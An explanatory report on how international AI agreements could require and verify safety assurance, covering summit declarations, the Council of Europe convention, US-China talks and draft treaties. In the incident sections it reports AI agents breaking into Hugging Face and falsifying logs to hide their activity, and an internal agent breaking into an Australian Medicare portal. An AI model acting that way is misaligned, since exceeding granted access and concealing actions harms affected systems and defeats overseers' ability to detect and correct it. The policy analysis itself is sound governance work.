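# Safety assurance in international AI agreements: what states could require of each other and who would verify it

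## What assurance means in an agreement between states

An assurance provision in an agreement between states requires each party to show, with evidence that others can examine, that the AI developed or used under its jurisdiction meets agreed safety conditions. The idea draws on financial auditing, in which accountants examine companies' books for investors who cannot do so themselves, and on arms control, in which inspectors check whether governments keep their treaties. AI assurance needs elements of both because private companies build most of the technology, while only states can sign treaties about it. Most proposals concern general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, and especially the most capable of these, known as frontier models.

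### Assurance and its neighbours

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term "assurance" to accountancy and describes it as measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the results and communicating the finding. Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief for developing countries, defines it similarly and adds that the assessor may be the developer itself, a firm under contract to it, or an independent body such as a university. But Professor Lukasz Szpruch said at a 2025 conference of accountants that AI assurance had no fixed definition yet, according to ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025).

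For agreements between states, a narrow sense of assurance is enough: assessing whether an AI system or its developer meets stated conditions, and communicating the result to those who rely on it. The conditions matter because two governments that each pronounce a model safe have told each other very little if one tested for help with biological weapons and the other for offensive language. Similarly, according to the UK guidance, an assessor without standards can offer advice but not assurance.

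A financial audit shows how assurance differs from four things that people confuse with it. When a company's directors tell potential investors that its accounts are accurate, they are making a promise. Publishing the accounts is transparency, which lets investors read the figures but not compare them with the bank statements and contracts behind them. An outside auditor provides assurance by making that comparison, under a duty of confidentiality, and publishing a signed opinion on whether the accounts follow the accounting rules. A regulator that uses the opinion, along with its own inquiries, to judge whether the company has obeyed the law is doing verification. If the regulator then fines the company, that is enforcement.

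The same differences apply to AI. A government that declares it will develop AI responsibly has made a promise. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, excludes agreements that consist only of such declarations from its analysis. Declarations may help to build norms, but they concern intentions, which inspectors cannot observe.

Transparency provides more assurance, but still not enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders cannot judge the most capable systems from public information, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It proposes giving auditors deep access to non-public material and having them publish conclusions that others can use. It also warns that audits could decline into box-ticking, and recommends an "auditor of auditors"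 modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The comparison with accountancy is limited, because an accountant signs off a year that has ended, whereas a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as developers change the model and the software around it.

Assurance concerns an AI system or its developer, while verification concerns a state and covers any process by which parties to an agreement judge whether another party is complying. *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), divides the process into monitoring, technical analysis and a judgement on compliance, and describes that judgement as frequently political. The party that must show its compliance is the Prover, and the party or body that judges it is the Verifier. Under some agreements,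 every state would be both Prover and Verifier at once.

Complying with an agreement is different from having safe models. A government could perform every duty in an agreement and still host a dangerous model because the agreed tests missed the danger. It could also breach the agreement by skipping a review, even if the model is harmless. A Verifier can gather some information without the Prover's help, through satellites and intelligence services.

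Enforcement begins once a Verifier has found a breach. The prospect of exposure may deter some governments, as UNIDIR observes, but a finding alone does not stop a project. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and outlines a treaty of its own. It leaves enforcement to the states, including the duty to pause a model's development.

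### Two layers

Within one country, a developer gives assurance to its government by handing over test results, security records and accounts of how it makes decisions about risk. An agreement between countries adds a second layer, in which that government gives assurance to other governments. It has to show them that its own supervision works: that the law covers the developers it should, that the regulator reads what it receives, and that nobody has quietly exempted a favoured project.

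Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others that relies mainly on the second layer. An International AI Organisation would certify states, and national regulators would supervise the companies. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Foreign officials would not need to read a company's secrets, but everyone abroad would depend on the home regulator's skill and honesty.

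AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, already face a version of this problem. Some tests need deep access and security clearance, and an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own jurisdiction, according to research by Marta Ziosi and others that Scholefield and colleagues cite. Other governments would then have to recognise results they cannot reproduce.

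A false assurance can enter at either layer. A developer may deceive its regulator, which passes the falsehood on in good faith, or the government and the developer may hide a project together. Better domestic auditing helps only in the first case. In the second, other states need evidence that the Prover does not control, so some technical proposals seek it directly from the machines. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the Prover is the operator of a computing cluster and must prove to an auditing Verifier that it ran no undeclared work there. In an agreement between states, the Prover is still the government, even when the evidence comes from a company's data centre.

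Where the state itself commands the AI, outsiders may see no first layer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves defence and national security out of its survey because AI laws frequently exempt them and governments often do not publish the rules that apply instead. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, excludes systems that suppliers place on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally have their treaty cover military models as well, which would require governments to show each other information that many of them do not show their own citizens.

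### How a frontier model is made, and where evidence can come from

Harack and colleagues identify three main inputs to a model: data, such as text; algorithms, the code that turns the data into a model; and compute. Compute means both the specialised chips and the amount of calculation done on them, measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

A compute threshold is a level of compute above which a duty or a ban applies. Negotiators can set one as a total, in FLOP, or as a processing speed, in FLOP per second, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains. In 2023 the Biden administration imposed reporting duties on developers who trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second (a round figure, for illustration) would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips running without pause would need about 116 days.

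Factories make the chips, and an operator installs them by the thousand in a data centre. During training, the chips process data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Fine-tuning then shapes its behaviour more closely. Anyone who holds the finished weights can run the model (inference) or modify it. Deployment means putting the model to use, whether publicly or only inside the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues insist on including internal use because a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

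| Stage | What happens | Evidence someone could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factories make AI chips, through a supply chain that spans several countries | Reports of sales and transfers, customs data, a registry of chips |
| Data centre | An operator installs the chips with power and networking | Satellite and infrared images, electricity use, on-site inspections |
| Training run | The chips adjust the model's weights | Cloud providers' reports of compute use, records of network traffic |
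| Finished weights | The developer fine-tunes, tests and stores the model | Evaluations, security audits, a safety case |
| Deployment | Customers or staff run the model | Continuous monitoring, incident reports, repeated evaluations |

Chips and buildings are physical, and Harack and colleagues consider compute easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms. But counting chips can establish only how much training a country could do, not whether the resulting model is safe.

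The later stages bear on safety directly, but the quality of the evidence is a problem. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording the test questions can significantly change the result, and that the UK's institute does not think evaluations can currently certify a system as safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. It can combine evaluations with other material, and its strength depends on the quality of that material. Their treaty uses measures from both ends of the table. A compute threshold identifies the models that deserve attention, and audits then examine those models and their developers.

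A count of training FLOP may miss part of what makes newer "reasoning" models capable, because they do more of their calculation while in use. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it on hardware that nobody is monitoring, so most of the useful evidence about these open-weight models has to be gathered before release.

### Why some states want such clauses and others refuse them

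The most common argument for international agreements is that AI can cause harm across borders. A company may train a model in one country, a criminal in a second may use it to attack computers in a third, and the laws of the victim's country may not apply to either of them. Scholefield and colleagues list this among the reasons why researchers favour international agreements over domestic rules alone. Careful AI developers also have a commercial interest in how careless developers abroad behave. Harack and colleagues point out that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl affected the prospects of civilian nuclear power in general.

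Another motive for seeking assurance is the fear of being the only state to hold back. A government may think a delay for safety testing is well worthwhile and still refuse to delay alone, because a rival could use the time to get ahead. Evidence that the rival is accepting the same delay makes the decision easier to defend at home.

Countries that import their AI want assurance for a simpler reason, which is to know what they are getting. India accounts for 16 percent of visitors to ChatGPT, second only to the United States, and Brazil is third with 5.8 percent, according to figures that Dias reports. Assurance from the exporting country would help if it covered the importer's concerns. Dias gives the example of a widely used bias test that has no category for caste, so an Indian regulator learns nothing about caste discrimination from a good score. Nuclear energy offers a partial precedent.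 The safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency made civil nuclear trade easier by assuring states that buyers would not turn imported material into weapons. The precedent is only partial because that assurance went from buyers to sellers, while assurance about finished AI products would mostly go from sellers to buyers.

Sovereignty is the most general reason governments have for refusing verification. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as a practical matter. A government's view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, so it will probably want a plausible way out, and an agreement that leaves too little room makes violation more likely. Supporters of verification can cite the principles that the UN Disarmament Commission developed in 1988, under which verification requires the explicit consent of the parties and is itself an expression of their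 sovereign rights. This answers the legal objection better than it answers the practical concerns of a minister who has to admit inspectors.

Secrecy is a harder problem. The information that proves compliance can also expose the state that provides it, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. For example, if a Verifier can confirm that every chip is in its declared place, a hostile military may learn which sites to target. Harack and colleagues expect technical methods to ease this tradeoff for data centres within a few years of serious effort, but see much poorer prospects for AI in weapons.

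A threshold that restricts only the largest training runs also gives smaller rivals time to catch up, so the leading country loses the most. Harack and colleagues describe, without fully endorsing, a pessimistic reading of history in which no agreement has ever significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitute. They grant that Cold War arms control restrained nuclear weapons somewhat, and that new technologies have sometimes led governments to examine, though not necessarily adopt, previously unthinkable arrangements.

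### Frontier and non-frontier countries

The burden of an assurance provision would fall mainly on a few countries. A frontier country is one under whose jurisdiction developers build the most capable general-purpose models, at present chiefly the United States and China. Every other country is a non-frontier country, whether it makes chips, hosts data centres, builds less capable models or only uses AI. The twenty "middle powers" in the mapping study, including Brazil, are somewhere between the frontier countries and those that only buy AI. Hardware is also concentrated. A study that Dias cites places 75 percent of the world's clusters of AI chips in the United States and 15 percent in China, and finds data centres able to train or run AI in only 33 countries.

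The line between the two groups moves. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a country can leave the frontier because developers elsewhere improved, without its own models getting any weaker. Falling behind in this way does not make the country's models correspondingly less dangerous. A model two years behind the leaders of 2030 may well be more capable than anything that exists in 2026.

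A fixed compute threshold has a different fault, which is that it becomes outdated. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold, while cheaper hardware lets more countries exceed it. Proposals for such thresholds therefore provide for regular revision.

Jurisdiction can also be unclear. A company headquartered in one country can rent a data centre in another, and developers have already split single training runs across several sites. If those sites are in different countries, the agreement has to specify which government is the Prover.

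## What states have agreed so far, and how much of it can be checked

No international text yet obliges any government to prove anything about a particular frontier model, so governments have not had to decide which of them is the Prover when a training run spans several countries. They have still signed or announced many texts on AI since 2023. To see how close each text comes to an assurance provision, we can ask whom it binds, what they must do, what evidence they must give, and who checks that evidence.

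### Summit declarations and company promises

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration there, as did the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response. They also placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the companies that build such models. But the declaration has no deadlines, reporting requirements or secretariat, so it would be hard to accuse a signatory of breaking it, even one that did nothing.

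A separate statement from the chair of the same summit came closer to assurance. In it, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, supported a role for governments in testing models before release.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a more substantive statement. They proposed to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe unless its developer reduced them, but left setting those thresholds to later work. Their examples included a model that helps someone make biological weapons and one that can evade human oversight. Chinese officials attended, but China did not sign. The declaration of the following summit, in Paris in February 2025, contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it for unrelated reasons.

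Companies promised more in Seoul than governments did. Sixteen of them, and later twenty, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, to publish a framework for staying below it, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. The last promise would be a strong safety rule if an outside body enforced it, but each company chooses its own threshold, assesses its own model and decides how much to publish. It has to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in the assessment. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind in 2025, and nobody is responsible under the commitments for pursuing the rest.

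### A treaty with reports but no inspectors

The only one of these texts that would legally bind states is the Framework Convention on AI, produced by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in early 2025. China has no part in it. The convention enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and this had not happened a year after it opened for signature.

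The convention's requirements resemble the two layers of assurance described above. Each party must adopt domestic measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and set up an independent mechanism to oversee compliance. It must also report to an international body, the Conference of the Parties, within two years of joining and periodically after that.

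These reports provide some evidence, but governments write them about their own actions. The convention gives the Conference no inspectors and no right to demand a developer's test results. If two parties disagree about compliance, they are to settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means.

The exemptions matter even more for frontier models. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. The convention would therefore do little to regulate a company that trained a very dangerous model and kept it in the laboratory. Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".

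### The United Nations and the proposal from Shanghai

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military matters. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the science each year. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. The Dialogue is a meeting for governments and others, with its first session scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva. Under the resolution, the co-chairs summarise the discussion. Their summary is not binding and is much easier to produce than a text that governments have to negotiate.

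The panel could still be useful to a future Verifier. Governments need to agree on what a dangerous capability is before they can agree on whether a model has one, and a panel with members from many countries may narrow their disagreement. But its mandate is to assess published knowledge, so it cannot require a company to show it an unreleased model.

In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and offered the city as its headquarters. He presented it as a way to coordinate AI development and governance, and particularly to share the benefits of AI with poorer countries, but the proposal did not include inspections.

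The table gives the answers for all of these and for the two understandings between the United States and China that the rest of the section covers.

| Text | Whom it binds | What they must do | Evidence they must give | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Nobody in law; 28 countries and the EU signed | Study the risks together and develop national policies | None | Nobody |
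| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Nobody in law; 27 countries and the EU signed, without China | Work towards thresholds for severe risk | None | Nobody |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Twenty companies, voluntarily | Set risk limits, publish a framework, hold back models that exceed the limits | The company's own publications | The company, and any outsiders it invites |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States that ratify, once it is in force | Manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Periodic reports by governments | National oversight bodies at home, a Conference of the Parties abroad |
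| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Nobody | Summarise the science and discuss governance | None | Nobody |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation, as proposed in 2025 | Nobody yet | Coordinate development and governance | None specified | Nobody named |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The two governments, politically | Exchange views and set up a channel | None specified | Nobody named |
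| US-China understanding on military AI (November 2026) | The two governments, by American officials' account | Keep humans involved in major military action | None specified | Nobody named |

### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

American and Chinese diplomats discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the officials who negotiate over tariffs now handle the talks, led by Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. China's commerce ministry announced in September 2026 that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

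When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, each government published its own version of the results. The Chinese version, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), covers AI in three sentences. The two sides agree to establish an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

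The American version is nearly the same in substance, judging by the White House statement reported in Yeni Şafak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus*. In that version, the next exchange is expected "by" November, and the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list has no such item and uses "AI". The discrepancy is small, but publishing separate accounts of one agreement leaves the two governments room to differ over larger things.

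Both governments publicly committed to the channel, which makes it firmer than anything an official has only described to a journalist. But neither version defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or names an office at either end. The governments agreed only to create the channel, so they could comply without ever sending a message through it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

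The two sides left the details of the channel to the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (APEC) in Shenzhen, according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). The channel was still not operating days before the summit. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that communication had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster.

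The agenda for Shenzhen was more ambitious than the September text. Bessent and He were to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and the emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Testing standards would be the most important of these for assurance, because they would let each government interpret the other's results. The newspaper also said the talks had produced few tangible results by then.

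### Whether the channel would have anything to carry

An AI incident will often begin inside a company. If the company does not tell its government, the government has nothing to report to other countries, even if a channel for doing so exists. A foreign government that hears nothing cannot tell whether there was no incident or one was concealed. Paul Triolo, who advises on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own large AI developers to disclose serious incidents to it. The two sides would then need a common threshold for alerting each other, and probably technical staff to do the work.

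Recent incidents support him. Reuters, as cited by VOA, reported that nearly 700 agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. A reporting duty would help only if the company had noticed the incident, and falsified logs make that less likely. In October 2026, outside investigators reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had sought information from a map application. Tencent's AI division acknowledged some unintended browsing but found no deliberate targeting or coordination, as AFP reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Chinese laboratories are afraid of revealing things that might hurt their reputation. Companies with this fear are unlikely to report through the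 channel voluntarily.

Some reporting duties already exist. California, for example, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. But that does not by itself give the US government a national system for informing the Chinese government, and the September agreement does not require either government to build one.

Even with good reports, the governments would have to decide which ones to share. Triolo suggests a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would cover many intrusions that did no damage, including some that are early signs of worse incidents. Chan's would produce fewer messages, so each government would reveal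 fewer embarrassing incidents. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

Several people VOA consulted defend the channel on more modest grounds. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, believes the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, but he still thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. On this view, the reporting rules may come after the talks, and demanding the rules first could mean getting neither. Triolo himself thinks a channel could stay useful in periods of tension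 if the two sides can protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

Another reply is that the victim can supply the report. Suppose an American company's AI agents accidentally break into a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese officials would see the intrusion and might suspect the American government. They could use the channel to ask, and the American government would have a reason to question the company and the legal powers to do so. The exchange might prevent retaliation even though the company had not reported the intrusion.

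This reply seems right about crises, but the channel provides little assurance because it works only for incidents that somebody abroad notices. If a model escapes its test environment and its developer catches it an hour later, there is no foreign victim, but another government would still want to know about the escape when judging how well its rival supervises AI. The channel also depends on someone answering. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

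### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

President Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In China's account, published the same day as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not say that Trump accepted this position. It mentions an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations in general, but no decision about military AI, no guardrails and no incident channel. The White House had not yet released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the meeting.

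American officials made the larger claims afterwards. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and called this one of the trip's major achievements. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An earlier understanding is better documented. When President Joe Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, both governments stated in their written accounts that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

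Without a text, readers have to infer the content of the new understanding from Bessent's remarks, which were inconsistent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle on its own would violate the first version but could comply with the second if a person had ordered the operation as a whole.

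The word "involved" is just as vague, since an officer who approves every machine recommendation within seconds is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. The understanding is an unwritten promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained publicly how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

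On the day of Bessent's interview, Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not indicate what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations.

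These remarks are difficult to reconcile with what Trump said at the APEC summit in the same city. He declared there that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he added that "we have to be careful", according to VOA. He may object to rules made by international organisations but accept rules made with Xi alone. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected global governance of AI by international bodies. But taken literally, "anything to control" also covers a two-country agreement. AFP also quotes Trump as saying that he does not mind guardrails so long as they do not put the United States in "a deep second position". A guardrail that slowed American developers would therefore have to slow Chinese ones visibly too, which would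 require some form of verification.

Xi's public position is more favourable to rules. In the summer of 2026 he called for more laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI, AFP reports. Asked about a declaration on AI supply chains that the United States had just signed with nine partners, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA. But supporting monitoring in general does not commit China to admitting foreign monitors, and Xi has not gone that far in anything he has said about Shenzhen. China also wants a world organisation based in Shanghai, while Trump speaks of an arrangement between two leaders, which would leave out every other country.

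The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Trump says Xi will attend and the two will meet there, according to the Russian news site aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

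## What an agreement could require

If Washington and Beijing ever go beyond dialogue, their negotiators will have to agree on what each party must do. The table lists the six main kinds of duty in published proposals, from least to most intrusive. The sample wording is simplified, and a real treaty would need an annex defining almost every term in it.

| Duty | Specimen wording | Harm it addresses | Evidence it generates |
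|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | "A party that learns that an AI system from its jurisdiction has entered another party's computers without permission notifies that party within 72 hours." | Damage that grows because the victim does not know about it | Dated reports, which the victim can compare with its own logs |
| Declare data centres and training runs | "Each party gives the others a register of its large data centres and announces each large training run before it starts." | A secret project that overtakes everyone else | A list that inspectors can compare with what they find |
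| Secure model weights | "Each party ensures that developers protect the weights of covered models against theft, and that auditors check the protection every year." | Thieves who run a stolen model without its safeguards | Audit reports and the results of simulated break-ins |
| Evaluate before release | "No party permits the release of a covered model until an accredited body has tested it for the listed capabilities." | A public model that helps people build weapons or attack computers | Test results and the methods behind them |
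| Obtain approval of a safety case | "No party permits a covered training run until the reviewing body has approved a safety case for it." | Dangers that a standard list of tests would miss | The developer's argument, its evidence and the reviewers' reasons |
| Respect a limit or a ban | "No party conducts or permits a training run above 10^24 FLOP." | Models that nobody knows how to test or control | Records and inspections showing that no such run took place |

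The order is approximate, because the duties that restrict a party most are not always the ones that expose most of its secrets. The more demanding duties also depend on the simpler ones. For example, nobody can check a ban on large training runs in a country that has not declared where it could carry them out.

### What a deadline would have changed in the Medicare case

A 2026 incident in Australia shows what a duty to notify could achieve. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The portal held aggregated statistics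 and no individual patient records, as the deputy prime minister stressed in BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of past runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

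News of the intrusion took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for up to 54 of those days, and for at least 29 more it knew but had not told Australia. The Australian government had the information for the last nine days before it reached the prime minister's office.

A 72-hour deadline would have shortened only the middle period. If it had run from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. Those weeks mattered because the flaw let an outsider run instructions on the server without an account or password. Anyone else who found it could have exploited it while OpenAI knew about it and Services Australia did not. But the deadline would not have revealed the intrusion sooner. Running the deadline from the intrusion would not help either, since the responsible government would be in breach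 before anybody knew about the intrusion.

The nine days at the end need a different remedy, a named office in each country that receives such reports and must pass them on. The 72 hours would also have had to cover both OpenAI's report to the US government and that government's message to Australia.

The main objection to a notification duty is that it rewards developers for not looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by reviewing its old runs, and a company that never does so has nothing to report. An agreement would therefore probably need to require developers to search their agents' logs regularly for unauthorised access. Negotiators would also have to decide whether an incident like this one must be reported. It meets the trigger that Paul Triolo suggested for the US-China channel, unauthorised access by an agent, but probably not Kyle Chan's standard of serious physical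 or economic harm.

Scholefield and colleagues also recommend incident reporting for a political reason. They think people may support strict rules only after seeing concrete harm, so a public record of incidents could build support for the more demanding duties.

### Declarations, security and tests

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed wording for declarations. The paper, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, drafts a treaty article by article. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each party would submit a register of its clusters within 120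 days and update it at least every 90 days, giving the location, type and number of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers.

The main objection to a register is that it would show an enemy what to target. Arms control has faced this problem before. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic arms through a classified agreement. Advance notice of a training run is more awkward commercially, because competitors would learn roughly when a new model is coming and how large it will be. The MIRI draft goes well beyond notice and would give officials supervised access to all the training code and data.

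Securing model weights should be the least controversial duty, since developers that sell access to their models already want to prevent theft. A thief with the weights can remove a model's safety filters and train it further for harmful purposes. Scholefield and colleagues point out that American inspectors already check cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, and suggest that accredited private firms could audit AI developers in a similar way. Open-weight models are harder to cover because a developer cannot protect weights that it intends to publish. The agreement must either exempt these models or, in effect, forbid the publication of the most capable ones. A duty to guard domestic companies' weights also would not bar governments, some of which are among the most capable thieves, from stealing weights abroad.

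A rule requiring evaluation before release would not cover internal agents, such as the one that entered the Medicare portal. Scholefield and colleagues propose requiring evaluations during development, at intervals that AI safety institutes approve. Public evaluators would do the most sensitive tests, with access to the model's inner workings, while private auditors could run standard tests without that access. This would catch problems earlier, but officials would be present throughout a company's most secret work, and nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance.

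### Approval and prohibition

An evaluation clause lets a model go ahead if the tests find nothing alarming, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that the risk is acceptable. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, argue that this is normal in other high-risk industries. American nuclear regulators, for example, set a goal that a reactor's core should be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The main objection is that AI developers cannot yet calculate such a figure for a model, least of all before they have trained it. Miotti and Wasil concede that developers cannot currently prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions.

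Requiring approval also gives whoever grants it the power to obstruct. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to give written permission for every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and either country could refuse. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same limits but gives the decision to a new international agency. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the developer may proceed, unless the agency has given notice that it is extending the period. Requiring written permission is safer if the reviewers are slow or overworked, but letting developers proceed after a deadline makes it harder for a government to block a competitor by doing nothing.

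A numerical limit avoids much of this discretion. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and argue that numbers prevent disputes over the meaning of qualitative language. They add that such precedents show that a measure is feasible, not that it will work. However, a limit forbids safe projects along with dangerous ones, and a single violator stands to gain more as others comply more faithfully.

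Some proposals would let one international laboratory work above the limit. Tolga Bilge's treaty, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, would allow only a joint laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This would let some frontier research continue, but it would also put the most powerful models in one institution, and governments would have to agree on who controlled it.

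### Three full proposals

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty outlined by Scholefield and colleagues depends on competent officials being able to tell acceptable models from unacceptable ones reliably enough to act on the result. Developers could continue above a compute threshold as long as a network of AI safety institutes was convinced that the risk was acceptable. Otherwise, governments would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would also require audits of security and of safety culture, a concept from the nuclear industry that covers whether staff understand the risks and give safety priority. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set the compute threshold. The proposals they review range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of ten thousand.

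Developers could call this overreach, because officials could stop an expensive project based on tests that cannot yet certify safety. Scher and colleagues think such arrangements are too weak. They believe nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, an institute's approval would mean very little for the systems that matter most.

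Their own agreement is based on a much more pessimistic view. They believe that building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could plausibly lead to human extinction if done with anything like today's methods. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of this would be unacceptable, and that many experts put the chance at about that level. They also argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so the halt has to come early and cover every country. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

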